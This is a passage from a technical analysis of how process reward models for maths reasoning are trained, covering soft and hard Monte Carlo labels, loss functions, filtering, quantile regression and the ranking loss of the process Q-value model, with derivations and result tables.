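Soft labels do better under every rule, but the difference is only three problems under the minimum rule, compared with 7.8 points under the maximum rule. Perfect scorers would not differ under either rule, because the any-success target keeps prefixes in the same order as q does, so the shared order does not by itself explain the small difference under the minimum rule.

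The difference probably comes from what a network can learn from the labels. With K = 8, OmegaPRM's value, prefixes with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 both get the hard label 1 almost every time, so they look the same in the training data. Hard labels still separate prefixes well at the low scores that the minimum rule mostly relies on, but hardly separate them at the high scores that the maximum rule relies on. Averages and products also depend on differences among good steps.

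*MM-PRM* explains the result differently. It argues that a hard threshold would misrepresent some sound steps in difficult problems, because those steps may have low estimates. That is true of a threshold such as 0.5. But under the any-success rule, a sound step with two successes in eight gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.25, so the hard label reflects the step's correctness better. Soft labels preserve the chance of a right final answer, which is also what best-of-N accuracy measures.

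The choice of learning rate may have favoured soft labels. *MM-PRM* reports that accuracy on this same test set was highest at 4 × 10⁻⁶ and dropped sharply at higher rates. It does not report a separate search for the hard-label scorer, which may have been more accurate at a different rate.

### A target between the average and the any-success rule

The plain average and the any-success rule are two ends of a scale, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, train on targets between them. They start from a common set-up in reinforcement learning, in which a language model earns a reward R of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and pays a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour. A constant η sets the price of drifting, which is low when η is high. The target for a prefix is the best balance of reward and penalty that the model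 could reach from there:

t = (1/η) ln(average of e^(ηR) over the original model's continuations).

If a share s of the continuations succeeds, the average is 1 − s + s × e^η, so

t = (1/η) ln(1 − s + s × e^η).

As η approaches 0, the target approaches s, the ordinary soft label. As η grows, it approaches 1 for any s above zero, which is the any-success label. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 continuations per prefix and used η = 2 or η = 10 in their main experiments. These values give the following targets:

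| Successes out of 16 | Soft label | η = 2 | η = 10 | Any-success label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1 |

The loss is still cross-entropy, and only the label changes. The target is no longer linear in s, so sampling errors do not cancel out. Suppose a prefix has a true success probability of q = 0.05, and η = 10. Applied to q, the formula gives a target of 0.70. With 16 continuations, however, 44% of such prefixes have no successes and get a target of 0. The average target is about 0.42, which is the score the model learns.

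Zhang, Wang and colleagues built their scorers on Llama-3.1-8B and selected solutions by the minimum rule. The table shows mean best-of-64 accuracy over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Solutions from | Test set | Soft labels | Entropy-regularised labels | Hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | GSM8K | 88.9 ± 0.3% | 89.5 ± 0.3% | 89.1 ± 0.2% |
| Mistral-MetaMath-7B | MATH (500 problems) | 39.7 ± 0.8% | 41.3 ± 0.6% | 40.1 ± 0.8% |
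| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | 89.6 ± 0.5% | 90.0 ± 0.4% | 89.3 ± 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | MATH (500 problems) | 50.9 ± 0.8% | 53.5 ± 0.5% | 53.1 ± 0.4% |

The new target beats the plain average by 1.6 and 2.6 points on MATH and by about half a point on GSM8K. Part of this gain may come from the choice of η. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report test-set results for eight values of η, while the soft-label baseline has no setting to tune. On GSM8K, the best-of-64 results are clearly better for η between 5 and 15 than for lower values. On MATH, they fall from 41.0% at η = 1 to 37.4% at η = 5, then rise to 40.2% at η = 15, which looks more like noise than a peak.

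Hard labels also beat soft ones in three of the four rows, by up to 2.2 points. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that hard labels also did better on MATH when they used the scorers to select solutions to train the generators further. After this training, the Mistral model solved 31.5% of the problems with hard labels and 30.4% with soft ones, and the DeepSeek model solved 43.8% with hard labels and 42.8% with soft ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that this differs from Luo and colleagues' finding. The Qwen team also came to prefer hard labels after filtering its data.

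The two results conflict less than they seem to, because step accuracy depends on where the scores lie relative to a threshold, while selection by the minimum rule depends only on their order. *MM-PRM* found almost no difference under that rule either. But order alone doesn't explain why hard labels should come out ahead. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that hard labels reduce the noise in training, since the Monte Carlo estimates are only approximate. This is true for prefixes from which the completer often succeeds, but hard labels are much noisier where it rarely does. With 16 continuations and q = 0.5, the soft label has a standard deviation of 0.13, while the hard label is almost always 1. At q = 0.05, the soft label's standard deviation is 0.05, while the hard label is close to a coin toss, with a 56% chance of being 1.

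## Qwen's comparison of hard and soft labels before and after filtering

Zhang and colleagues, who build the Qwen models at Alibaba, compared hard and soft labels in 2025. On raw Monte Carlo data they found little difference. After they removed solutions where the Monte Carlo labels didn't match a judging model's judgments, hard labels did much better. However, the two scorers also differed in their training loss, because Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.

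### Squared error and its gradient

For a step with score p and label s, the squared-error loss is

L = (p − s)².

Its derivative with respect to the score is 2(p − s). Multiplying by the derivative of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), gives the derivative with respect to the logit:

∂L/∂z = 2(p − s) × p(1 − p).

Cross-entropy gives a gradient of just p − s, because its own derivative with respect to p has p(1 − p) in the denominator. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) also derives the converse, that a loss whose gradient is proportional to the error p − s has to be cross-entropy, up to a constant.

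The extra factor is at most 0.25, and it is close to zero when the score is close to 0 or 1. For a wrong step with the label 0, the derivatives are as follows:

| Current score | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.002 |

Under squared error, the push is strongest at a score of about 0.67 and shrinks above that, so a confidently wrong model corrects itself very slowly. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds a similar factor for classifiers with many classes and shows that they learn substantially more slowly with squared error. *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) advises against squared error for logistic regression, partly because the loss never exceeds 1 however wrong the prediction is. The slowness does help when a label is wrong, because the label barely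 moves a score that is confidently right.

Both losses nevertheless have the same minimum. If the model cannot tell a group of prefixes apart, it gives them all the same score p. Let m be their average label. The average squared error is (p − m)² plus the variance of the labels, which does not depend on p, so the best score is m. The average cross-entropy gradient is p − m, which is also zero at m. Cross-entropy therefore recovers the mean exactly, although *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) states in a footnote that it does so only approximately.

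Squared error and cross-entropy weigh the remaining errors differently when the model cannot reach the minimum. Squared error penalises a score of 0.05 where q is 0.01 as much as a score of 0.54 where q is 0.50, while cross-entropy penalises the first error about eight times as much as the second. This can matter for the product rule, where scoring a step 0.05 instead of 0.01 makes the whole solution's score five times as high.

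### A first trial without a clear winner

Zhang and colleagues started with about 500,000 problems with known answers. Qwen models of 7 and 72 billion parameters wrote six to eight solutions to each, and a model of the same size continued every prefix eight times. They assigned hard labels by the any-success rule and removed all steps after the first one with a label of 0. For comparison, they also trained a scorer on the human labels of PRM800K.

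| Training labels | Loss | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, hard | Cross-entropy | 65.5% | 40.2 |
| Monte Carlo, soft | Squared error | 64.4% | 40.2 |
| Human (PRM800K) | Cross-entropy | 64.9% | 56.5 |
| None (majority voting) | – | 66.2% | – |

The best-of-8 figures are averages over seven benchmarks. Hard labels scored higher on five and tied on two. Minerva Math and OlympiadBench account for about two thirds of the total difference.

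On ProcessBench, the two Monte Carlo scorers differed by at most 0.6 F1 points on any of the four problem sets. The gap may be small because the any-success target ranks prefixes in the same order as q, and a separate threshold for each scorer can compensate for most of the difference in scale.

Both scorers also rejected most of the flawless OlympiadBench solutions. The hard-label scorer passed 28.0% of them, compared with 90.2% of the flawless GSM8K solutions, and the soft-label scorer passed 29.2% and 93.3%. The scorer trained on human labels passed 87.3% and 95.3%. Scores that follow q would produce this pattern, because a sound step in an olympiad problem may have a low chance of success and fall below a threshold chosen on grade-school problems.

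### Stricter thresholds for hard labels

Zhang and colleagues also varied the cut-off for hard labels on 3 million solutions. A step counted as correct if its Monte Carlo estimate exceeded the threshold, so 0 is the any-success rule and 7/8 requires all eight continuations to succeed. Zhang and colleagues report these results:

| Threshold | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.5% | 40.2 |
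| 1/8 | 65.3% | 40.2 |
| 2/8 | 65.0% | 39.0 |
| 3/8 | 64.8% | 37.9 |
| 4/8 | 64.9% | 36.6 |
| 5/8 | 64.5% | 35.6 |
| 6/8 | 64.6% | 33.6 |
| 7/8 | 64.4% | 29.5 |

All eight scorers were trained on hard labels, so this experiment isolates the effect of the labels better than the comparison with soft labels does. The target rises with q at every threshold, so scorers that learned their targets exactly would all rank prefixes the same way. The 10.7-point drop in F1 must therefore come from limits on what a real network can learn. At a threshold of 7/8, the target is q^8, which is only 0.004 for a prefix with q = 0.5. The labels then hardly distinguish that prefix from a hopeless one, although the distinction is important for finding errors. If the researchers also kept removing every step after the first one labeled 0, stricter thresholds would have shortened the training solutions.

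### What filtering does to the labels

For the second trial, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct check the 3 million solutions step by step. They kept a solution only if the model and the any-success labels agreed on where the error was, which left 1.5 million solutions.

| Labels and loss | Best-of-8, before | Best-of-8, after | F1, before | F1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, cross-entropy | 65.4% | 67.2% | 40.2 | 66.5 |
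| Soft, squared error | 65.4% | 65.4% | 40.2 | 49.3 |

The 65.4% for soft labels before filtering may be a mistake in the chart, because elsewhere the paper gives 64.4% for soft labels on 3 million solutions. If 64.4% is right, hard labels' lead in best-of-8 accuracy grew only from 1.1 to 1.8 points after filtering. The strong evidence for hard labels is therefore the 17.2-point gap in F1.

This gap depends on the filter, which does not treat the two kinds of label equally. There are four cases:

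| Judging model's verdict | Successes out of 8 | Hard label | Soft label | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | Kept |
| Sound step | 0 | 0 | 0 | Removed |
| First error | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | Removed |
| First error | 0 | 0 | 0 | Kept |

Soft labels reflect correctness better than hard labels when a few continuations from a wrong step succeed, as in the third step of the cosine solution. The filter removes solutions with such steps but keeps sound steps from which few continuations succeed, and hard labels reflect correctness better for those. After filtering, the hard labels match the judging model's verdict on every remaining step, while the soft labels differ from it wherever a continuation from a sound step failed. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can locate errors, so hard labels have an advantage there before training starts.

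### Two explanations for the advantage of hard labels

Zhang and colleagues argue that a step is either correct or not, so soft labels below 1 on correct steps make it harder for the model to tell right steps from wrong ones. This explanation fits the filtered data, where the two sets differ only in these labels. It also fits the much smaller lead in best-of-8 accuracy, which depends on final answers. Zhang and colleagues call these low labels noise, but more continuations would not bring them up to 1.

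They also argue that eight continuations give only a crude estimate of q, but the hard labels come from the same eight continuations, and the two scorers had the same F1 before filtering. Sampling error could still explain part of the later gap, because the filter removes errors only in the hard labels. If all eight continuations from a sound step fail by chance, the filter removes the whole solution, but if a sound step has q = 0.5 and only two continuations succeed, it stays in the data with a soft label of 0.25.

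One could separate the two explanations by re-estimating the soft labels with 64 continuations while keeping the filtered solutions and hard labels unchanged. This would cut the sampling error by almost two thirds. If hard labels kept most of their lead, the difference between q and correctness would be the more likely cause.

*Prediction Aided by Surrogate Training* (2024) shows that soft labels from an ideal proxy lead to calibrated predictions, while hard labels from the same proxy do not. This general result favours soft labels, but it assumes that the proxy estimates the quantity one wants to predict. Monte Carlo estimates meet this condition if one wants to predict q, but not if one wants to predict whether a step is correct.

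*GenPRM* (2025) cites the Qwen result as evidence that hard labels are better than soft ones, without mentioning the filter. It also notes that many steps with an estimate above 0 are wrong, and therefore proposes a different label, based on the estimate after a step divided by the estimate before it. A remark that leaves the chance of success at 0.1 gets a ratio of 1, while a false step that lowers it from 0.75 to 0.25 gets 0.33. This addresses the problem of sound steps with a low q, but the ratio is noisy for those steps, since getting one success instead of two after the step halves it.

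### The loss changed together with the labels

Zhang and colleagues paired hard labels with cross-entropy and soft labels with squared error, but did not try the other two combinations. *SCOPE* (2025) uses the same pairings, on the grounds that cross-entropy suits classification and squared error suits continuous values. But cross-entropy also accepts soft labels, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* gives a single formula for both kinds of label.

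Squared error may have put the soft-label scorer at a disadvantage. If the model gives a wrong step a score of 0.95 during training, the step's label is 0 in both filtered sets, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is 0.95 under cross-entropy but only 0.09 under squared error. A higher learning rate could make up for smaller gradients overall, but the steps the model confidently misjudges would still count for little relative to the others. A scorer most needs to learn from these misjudged steps to do well on ProcessBench.

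The choice of loss is unlikely to explain the whole 17.2-point difference, since the same two losses gave equal F1 before filtering, but it could have mattered more once the labels were cleaner. Training a scorer with cross-entropy on the filtered soft labels would show how much of the difference comes from the loss, but Zhang and colleagues do not report this experiment.

The Qwen paper reports a cleaner test of the labels on a smaller set of 860,000 solutions. With hard Monte Carlo labels, F1 was 40.1. Replacing them with the judging model's labels on the same solutions raised F1 by about six points, to 46.5. Filtering then reduced the set to about 350,000 solutions and left F1 almost unchanged at 46.3.

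Filtering oddly raised F1 by 6 points on this smaller set and by 26 on the larger one. Without the filter, increasing the data from 860,000 to 3 million solutions made no difference to F1. The two sets also differed in which models wrote the solutions, but it is unclear whether this explains the result. The two scorers trained on filtered hard labels differed by 20 points, more than the gap between hard and soft labels that the trial is known for, so the size of that gap may not hold on other data.

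### The best rule for combining scores depends on the labels

All the best-of-8 results so far used the product rule. Zhang and colleagues also scored solutions by their lowest and last step scores, which gave these averages over the seven benchmarks:

| Training labels | Solutions | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, hard | 860,000 | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| Monte Carlo, hard | 3 million | 64.0% | 65.5% | 66.9% |
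| Monte Carlo, soft | 3 million | 63.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Judging model | 860,000 | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

The last-step rule was best for all four scorers with Monte Carlo labels, and the minimum rule was best for the other two. The product rule slightly beat the last-step rule with human labels and tied with it with the judging model's labels.

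These differences are large enough to change conclusions. The scorer trained on human labels beats the one trained on hard Monte Carlo labels from 3 million solutions by 1.6 points under the minimum rule, but trails it by 2.2 under the last-step rule. Hard labels beat soft labels by 0.3 points under the minimum rule and 1.4 under the last-step rule. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their first trial that no scorer could beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%, but the hard-label scorer from that trial beats it under the last-step rule.

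A comparison that uses only one rule therefore tests the rule as well as the loss. If one loss trains scores that follow q and another trains scores that follow correctness, the product rule may give better results for the second even if both scorers learned equally well. Reporting each scorer's best result on the test problems would also be unfair, because a scorer and a rule can do well together by chance. It would be fairer to choose each scorer's rule on separate problems and then test the scorer once with that rule.

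The pattern is also less regular than it appears in the table. When Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote the solutions, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd labels reached 69.3% with the last-step rule, 69.5% with the product and 69.4% with the minimum. With the Math-Shepherd team's released scorer, the last-step rule had no advantage for either generator. That scorer gave its lowest score to the final step in 44.5% of the 7-billion-parameter generator's solutions, so the minimum and last-step rules often used the same number.

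Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the scorer that Zhang and colleagues released, performed best with the product rule (67.6%) and worst with the last-step rule (66.1%). It was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels that had passed through the filter. It behaves like a scorer trained on human labels, which is further evidence that filtering turns Monte Carlo labels into labels of correctness.

### Quantile regression

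Squared error and cross-entropy both train a score towards the average label. For some purposes, a cautious estimate is more useful. Park and colleagues wanted to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem. If each solution is right with probability q, the number needed for a probability C of at least one right answer is

N = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − q), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, this gives 7 solutions at q = 0.5 and 17 at q = 0.25. If the scorer outputs 0.5 but the true value is 0.25, seven solutions include a correct answer only 87% of the time. An average that is too high for some problems and too low for others therefore leaves many problems with too few samples.

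Park and colleagues instead trained their scorer to output quantiles. The 10% quantile is the value that the success rate falls below in only one case out of ten. For a quantile β, output r and Monte Carlo estimate s, the loss is

L = β × max(0, s − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − s).

With β = 0.1, an output that is too high adds nine times as much loss as one that is too low by the same amount. If a share F of the labels in a group lies below the output r, the average derivative of the loss with respect to r is (1 − β)F − β(1 − F), or F − β. The loss is therefore lowest where a share β of the labels lies below the output. If half the prefixes in a group have an estimate of 0.2 and half have 0.8, squared error trains the output towards 0.5, while this loss trains it towards the 10% quantile, 0.2.

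They started from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and retrained a small number of its parameters to predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. They trained on 500 MATH training problems, with eight solutions per problem and eight continuations per prefix. They used the median as the score and measured the mean squared difference between the score and the Monte Carlo estimate. Across six generators, this difference fell from between 0.10 and 0.24 to between 0.07 and 0.13 on MATH problems. On the harder AIME competition problems, it fell from between 0.19 and 0.41 to below 0.08.

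Part of the original error comes from using the scorer for something it was not trained to do. It was trained on filtered hard labels, which record correctness, but Park and colleagues measured how well it predicts the success of particular, often weaker, models. Their baselines only adjusted the finished scores, for example by stretching them or by replacing each with the success rate observed among similar scores. Retraining with the quantile loss beat these baselines, which shows that retraining helps but not that the quantile loss works better than squared error.

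The quantiles did help in deciding how many solutions to sample. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH problems, choosing the best of 64 solutions gave 64.4% accuracy. Setting the number of solutions by the 10% quantile gave 62.2% with 36% of the samples. The original scores were so inflated that the formula set the number at about one solution per problem, and accuracy was 46.7%. Park and colleagues still used the original scores to choose among the solutions, because that only requires the scores to rank them correctly.

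Sampling noise is a bigger problem for quantiles than for averages. If many prefixes all have q = 0.5, their Monte Carlo estimates average 0.5, but with eight continuations per prefix the 10% quantile of the estimates is 0.25. The scorer then learns a lower bound that partly reflects the small number of continuations. More continuations per prefix would reduce this error, but more prefixes would not. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) also notes that developers have to fix the quantile levels before training and that the loss fits each level separately. Nothing in such a loss prevents the 10% quantile from coming out above the median.

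## The process Q-value model: deriving a ranking loss

Li and Li (ICLR 2025) train the process Q-value model to rank the steps within a solution instead of predicting each step's label. Yes/no labels give only part of that ranking, so they derive the rest from an assumption about how the chance of success changes as a solution gets longer.

### The Q-value of a step

In reinforcement learning, the Q-value of an action is the reward one can expect after taking it. Li and Li treat each step as an action, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is then the success probability q, and they define the Q-value as its logit:

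Q = ln(q/(1 − q)).

For example, a q of 0.9 gives a Q-value of 2.20, and a q of 0.1 gives −2.20. Ranking steps by Q gives the same order as ranking them by q.

The Q-value depends on which model continues the solution. Li and Li want the Q-values of an ideal policy, where the policy is whatever chooses the actions, here a language model. They argue that rewarding each step by the change in Q would lead to the same best behaviour as rewarding the final answer. In this argument, they treat the Q-value of a prefix as the average of the Q-values after the next step. That is true of q but not of Q, which is the logit of q. If the next step leads to q = 0.9 or q = 0.5 with equal probability, the prefix has q = 0.7 and a Q-value of 0.85, but the two later Q-values average 1.10. This doesn't affect the ranking, because Li and Li prove the order for q and then apply it to Q.

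### From the assumption to the ranking

The assumption is that the ideal policy is much more likely to follow a correct prefix with a correct step than with a wrong one, and that it is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

Take a correct prefix that ends at step n, and look ahead to step m. By then the solution is either still correct, with probability c, or it has gone wrong. Let G be the chance of a right answer from a correct prefix at step m, and B the chance from a wrong one. The success probability at step n is then

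q_n = c × G + (1 − c) × B.

Subtracting G from both sides gives

q_n − G = −(1 − c) × (G − B).

G is larger than B by assumption, so the right-hand side is negative and the earlier correct step has the lower success probability. The later prefix has already passed some of the points where an error could occur.

For a wrong prefix at step n, let r be the probability that the solution has recovered by step m. Then q_n = r × G + (1 − r) × B, and subtracting B gives

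q_n − B = r × (G − B).

This is positive, so the earlier wrong step has the higher success probability, because more steps remain in which to recover. With G = 0.8, B = 0.1, c = 0.9 and r = 0.05, q is 0.73 for an earlier correct step and 0.8 for a later one, while it is 0.135 for an earlier wrong step and 0.1 for a later one.

The gap between the groups is wide because both are compared with the problem alone, before any step. Suppose the first step is correct with probability 0.9, and G and B are as before. The problem alone then has q = 0.73. A correct first step raises q by 0.07, and a wrong one lowers it by 0.63. The drop is nine times as large as the rise because a correct step was nine times as likely as a wrong one. The advantage shrinks for errors late in a long solution, because a long run of correct steps is less likely. If each step is correct with probability 0.9, the first ten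 are all correct with probability only 0.35.

Li and Li combine these comparisons into one ranking. For the cosine solution, whose first two steps are correct and whose last two count as wrong, it is

Q(step 4) < Q(step 3) ≪ Q₀ < Q(step 1) < Q(step 2),

where Q₀ is the Q-value of the problem alone and ≪ means "far below".

The proof supports the ranking only on average, because G and B are averages over all correct and all wrong prefixes that the policy might reach. A particular correct step can still lower the success probability. Suppose the policy continues with an easy method (q = 0.9) half the time, with a sound but laborious method (q = 0.5) 30% of the time, and otherwise with an error from which it never recovers. The prefix has q = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. Correct next steps average 0.75, as the theorem requires, but the laborious method lowers q to 0.5.

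The order among wrong steps also requires that a wrong prefix can become correct again. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* shows that this depends on whether the style of reasoning lets a later step retract a claim. If each step only adds claims, a prefix with an error stays wrong, so r = 0 and the formula gives a difference of zero between wrong steps.

### The check on 256 solutions

Li and Li tested the assumption with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, in place of the ideal policy. They took 128 correct and 128 incorrect solutions, each longer than six steps, from a dataset of preferred and rejected maths solutions, and sampled 32 continuations from every step. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct was the completer that labelled the next steps. It might repair early errors and so hide them, so Li and Li used only statistics from after the fifth step.

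Correct next steps and right final answers were both more common after correct prefixes, as the assumption requires. The success rate rose along the correct steps and was generally above 0.5. Along the wrong steps, it mostly fell and was generally below 0.15.

The difference between the groups is large enough to support the assumption for this model. The rise and fall within each group are weaker evidence, because selecting solutions by their outcome would produce much the same pattern whatever made a step correct. Suppose a prefix has q = 0.5 and the next step leads to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. The average over all solutions stays at 0.5. Among solutions that end well, nine out of ten went through the better step, so their average after the step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

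Averages by position also don't show how often two neighbouring correct steps in a single solution follow the predicted order, which is the order the loss trains. Even 32 continuations would give only a rough answer, because at q = 0.5 the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.09, more than the rise of 0.07 in the example above.

### Turning the ranking into a loss

Li and Li start from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists. Each item again has a weight of e^score, and the probability of choosing an item from a set is its share of the set's total weight.

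Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the network's scores for the correct steps of a solution, in order, and w₁, w₂ and so on its scores for the wrong steps. The reference score c₀ stands for the problem alone. The full loss for a solution with H steps is

L_full = −(1/H) × (S_wrong + S_correct),

where

- S_wrong is the sum, over the wrong steps from the second onwards, of ln[e^(w_t) / (e^(w₁) + … + e^(w_t))];
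- S_correct is the sum, over the reference score and all correct steps, of ln[e^(c_t) / (e^(c₀) + … + e^(c_t) + R)];
- R is the sum of e^(w + ζ) over all wrong steps, and ζ (zeta) is the margin.

Each term of S_correct compares one correct step's score with the reference score and the scores of all earlier correct steps and all wrong steps. The term is close to zero if the step has nearly all the weight, and strongly negative if it has little. Raising S_correct therefore pushes each correct step's score above those of earlier correct steps and all wrong steps. The term for the reference score compares it only with the wrong steps' scores, so it pushes them below the reference.

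S_wrong should push each later wrong step below the earlier ones, but the printed formula does the opposite. Its terms are highest when a wrong step scores above all the wrong steps before it. With scores of −3 and −5, which are in the order the theorem requires, this part adds 2.13 to the loss before the division by H, compared with 0.13 if the scores are swapped. To match the theorem, the weights in the denominator should run from step t to the last wrong step. The 2024 version of the paper has the same formula. The formula may be a misprint that isn't in the code, but it makes any result for the full loss harder to interpret.

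The practical loss leaves out S_wrong and sets the reference score to 0:

L = −(1/|C|) × S_correct, with c₀ = 0,

where |C| is the number of correct steps. Li and Li drop the order among wrong steps because of how the training labels arise. Existing datasets usually mark everything after the first error as wrong without checking it, so some of these steps may be sound, and their order would then have no basis. The full loss also did worse in their tests.

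In the practical loss, however, each unchecked step still adds weight to R. If step 5 repaired an error in step 3, step 5 would count as another wrong step, and training would lower its score.

### A worked example

Suppose a solution has two correct steps with scores of 1 and 2, and one wrong step. The margin is 4, one of the values Li and Li used in their main experiments. If the wrong step scores −3, its weight in the loss is e^(−3 + 4) = 2.72, as if it had scored 1. If it scores 0, its weight is e⁴ = 54.6.

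| Term | Wrong step scores −3 | Wrong step scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score, 0 | ln(3.72) − 0 = 1.31 | ln(55.6) − 0 = 4.02 |
| First correct step, 1 | ln(6.44) − 1 = 0.86 | ln(58.3) − 1 = 3.07 |
| Second correct step, 2 | ln(13.8) − 2 = 0.63 | ln(65.7) − 2 = 2.19 |
| Sum | 2.80 | 9.27 |
| Loss (sum divided by 2) | 1.40 | 4.63 |

The steps are in the same order in both columns, with the wrong step at the bottom, so the difference in loss comes from the size of the gap. The formula sums three terms but divides by the number of correct steps, which is two. As printed, it is undefined for a solution whose first step is wrong, because |C| is then 0, so an implementation has to handle such solutions separately.

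### What the margin does

The margin multiplies the weight of every wrong step by e^ζ, or about 55 when ζ = 4. A correct step must then score 4 points above a wrong one to have the same weight. Training widens the gap further because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

A large margin also delays learning the order of the correct steps. In the example, the term for the second correct step pushes down the score of the first with a strength equal to the first step's share of the total weight. That share is 0.20 when the wrong step scores −3 but only 0.04 when it scores 0, because the wrong step then has most of the weight. Li and Li found that moderate margins worked best in their tests, and they give the same reason for the poor results of very large ones.

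The margin also changes what a score means. For example, for single-step solutions with no margin, and with the missing divisor replaced by 1, the practical loss is −ln σ(Q) for a correct step and −ln(1 − σ(Q)) for a wrong one, which is binary cross-entropy. If the network cannot tell a group of steps apart and half of them are correct, the score that minimizes the loss is 0, or 0.5 after the sigmoid. A margin of 4 lowers that score to −2, or 0.12 after the sigmoid. Li and Li print the sigmoid of their scores as an estimated probability of reaching the right answer, but the margin makes this interpretation unreliable for uncertain steps.

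The loss also contains no information about the true size of the gap between two Q-values. If every label is right and the network can separate the steps perfectly, spreading the scores further apart can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Scores of 10, 20 and −30 give a far lower loss than 1, 2 and −3, even if the second set contains the true Q-values. Li and Li write that their loss can estimate Q-values without bias, but the theory supports only the order of the estimates.

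### A reference score of 0 for every problem

In the theory, the reference score Q₀ is the Q-value of the problem alone, which varies with difficulty. Q₀ is 0.99 for a problem that the policy solves 73% of the time and −6.9 for one that it solves 0.1% of the time. Li and Li simplify the computation by setting Q₀ to 0 for every problem, which amounts to assuming an even chance of success.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss changes when the same constant is added to every step score, because the reference stays at 0. In the worked example with the wrong step at −3, adding 1 to all three step scores raises the loss from 1.40 to 1.73, and subtracting 1 lowers it to 1.27.

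Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, object that the process Q-value model relies on comparisons between neighbouring steps and does not model the final outcome, which makes scores from different solutions hard to compare. Anchoring Q₀ at 0 partly answers this objection. All solutions to one problem have the same true Q₀, so the anchor shifts their ideal scores equally and cannot change which solution ranks highest. The shift differs between problems, however, so equal scores on a hard problem and an easy one don't mean that the two solutions are equally likely to reach a correct answer.

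This could even be an advantage for locating errors. Sound steps in very hard problems tend to fall below a threshold on q. If scores are measured from the problem's own starting point, sound steps should score near or above 0 and real errors well below 0. A trained network may not produce such scores, because the margin also shifts them.

### Classification as a limiting case

Li and Li also claim that their framework includes ordinary classification as a special case. Suppose the ideal policy always writes a correct next step after a correct prefix and a wrong one after a wrong prefix. It then always succeeds from a correct prefix and always fails from a wrong one, so q = 1 for every correct step and q = 0 for every wrong step. A yes/no label for correctness therefore equals the success probability, and cross-entropy trains the network to predict it.

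This limit requires a nearly perfect policy, because the chance of staying correct is the product of the chances at each remaining step. With ten steps left, a policy that gets each step right 99% of the time stays correct 90% of the time. At 90% per step, it stays correct 35% of the time. The limit also requires that the policy never corrects an error.

In that limit, all correct steps have the same success probability, and so do all wrong steps. Correct steps then can't be ranked against each other, although that ranking is the main thing the new loss adds to the labels. The claim also concerns labels more than losses, since cross-entropy on soft labels recovers q without that limit.

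### An ideal policy and ordinary completers

The ranking applies to an ideal policy, but the training labels come from Math-Shepherd, whose completer was an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Li and Li use these labels to decide which steps are correct, then use the theorem to rank the correct ones. They do not use each step's estimated success probability, which could have shown whether q really rises.

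The practical loss can reverse the true order of two steps. The any-success rule labels the false third step of the cosine solution correct, so the loss pushes its score above that of step 2. If the success probability fell from 0.75 at step 2 to 0.25 at step 3, this order is wrong even for the completer that produced the labels. Cross-entropy would push both scores towards 1, which is also wrong for step 3, but it would not push step 3's score above step 2's.

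Even if each prefix were judged soundly, a problem would remain that *StepWiser* (2025) describes for labels based on estimated Q-values. Such labels do not distinguish between a step that raises the success probability from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. If all the prefixes involved count as correct, the practical loss ranks the later step higher in both cases.

A stronger policy would not necessarily fit the theory better, because the best possible solver would often notice a false identity, go back and reach the right answer anyway. Its success probability might be close to 1 from both correct and wrong prefixes, so the gap between G and B would almost vanish. The assumption fits a policy that reasons reliably from true statements but rarely rechecks what it has already written. Many models that wrote short solutions in 2024 fit this description fairly well, but models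 that routinely check and revise their work fit it less well.

### Later steps above earlier ones

A rising score makes sense if it estimates the chance of success, since each correct step leaves fewer opportunities for error. There is less reason for the score to rise if it is meant to measure correctness, because "568 − 360 = 208" is no more correct than the earlier step "Cosine repeats every 360°".

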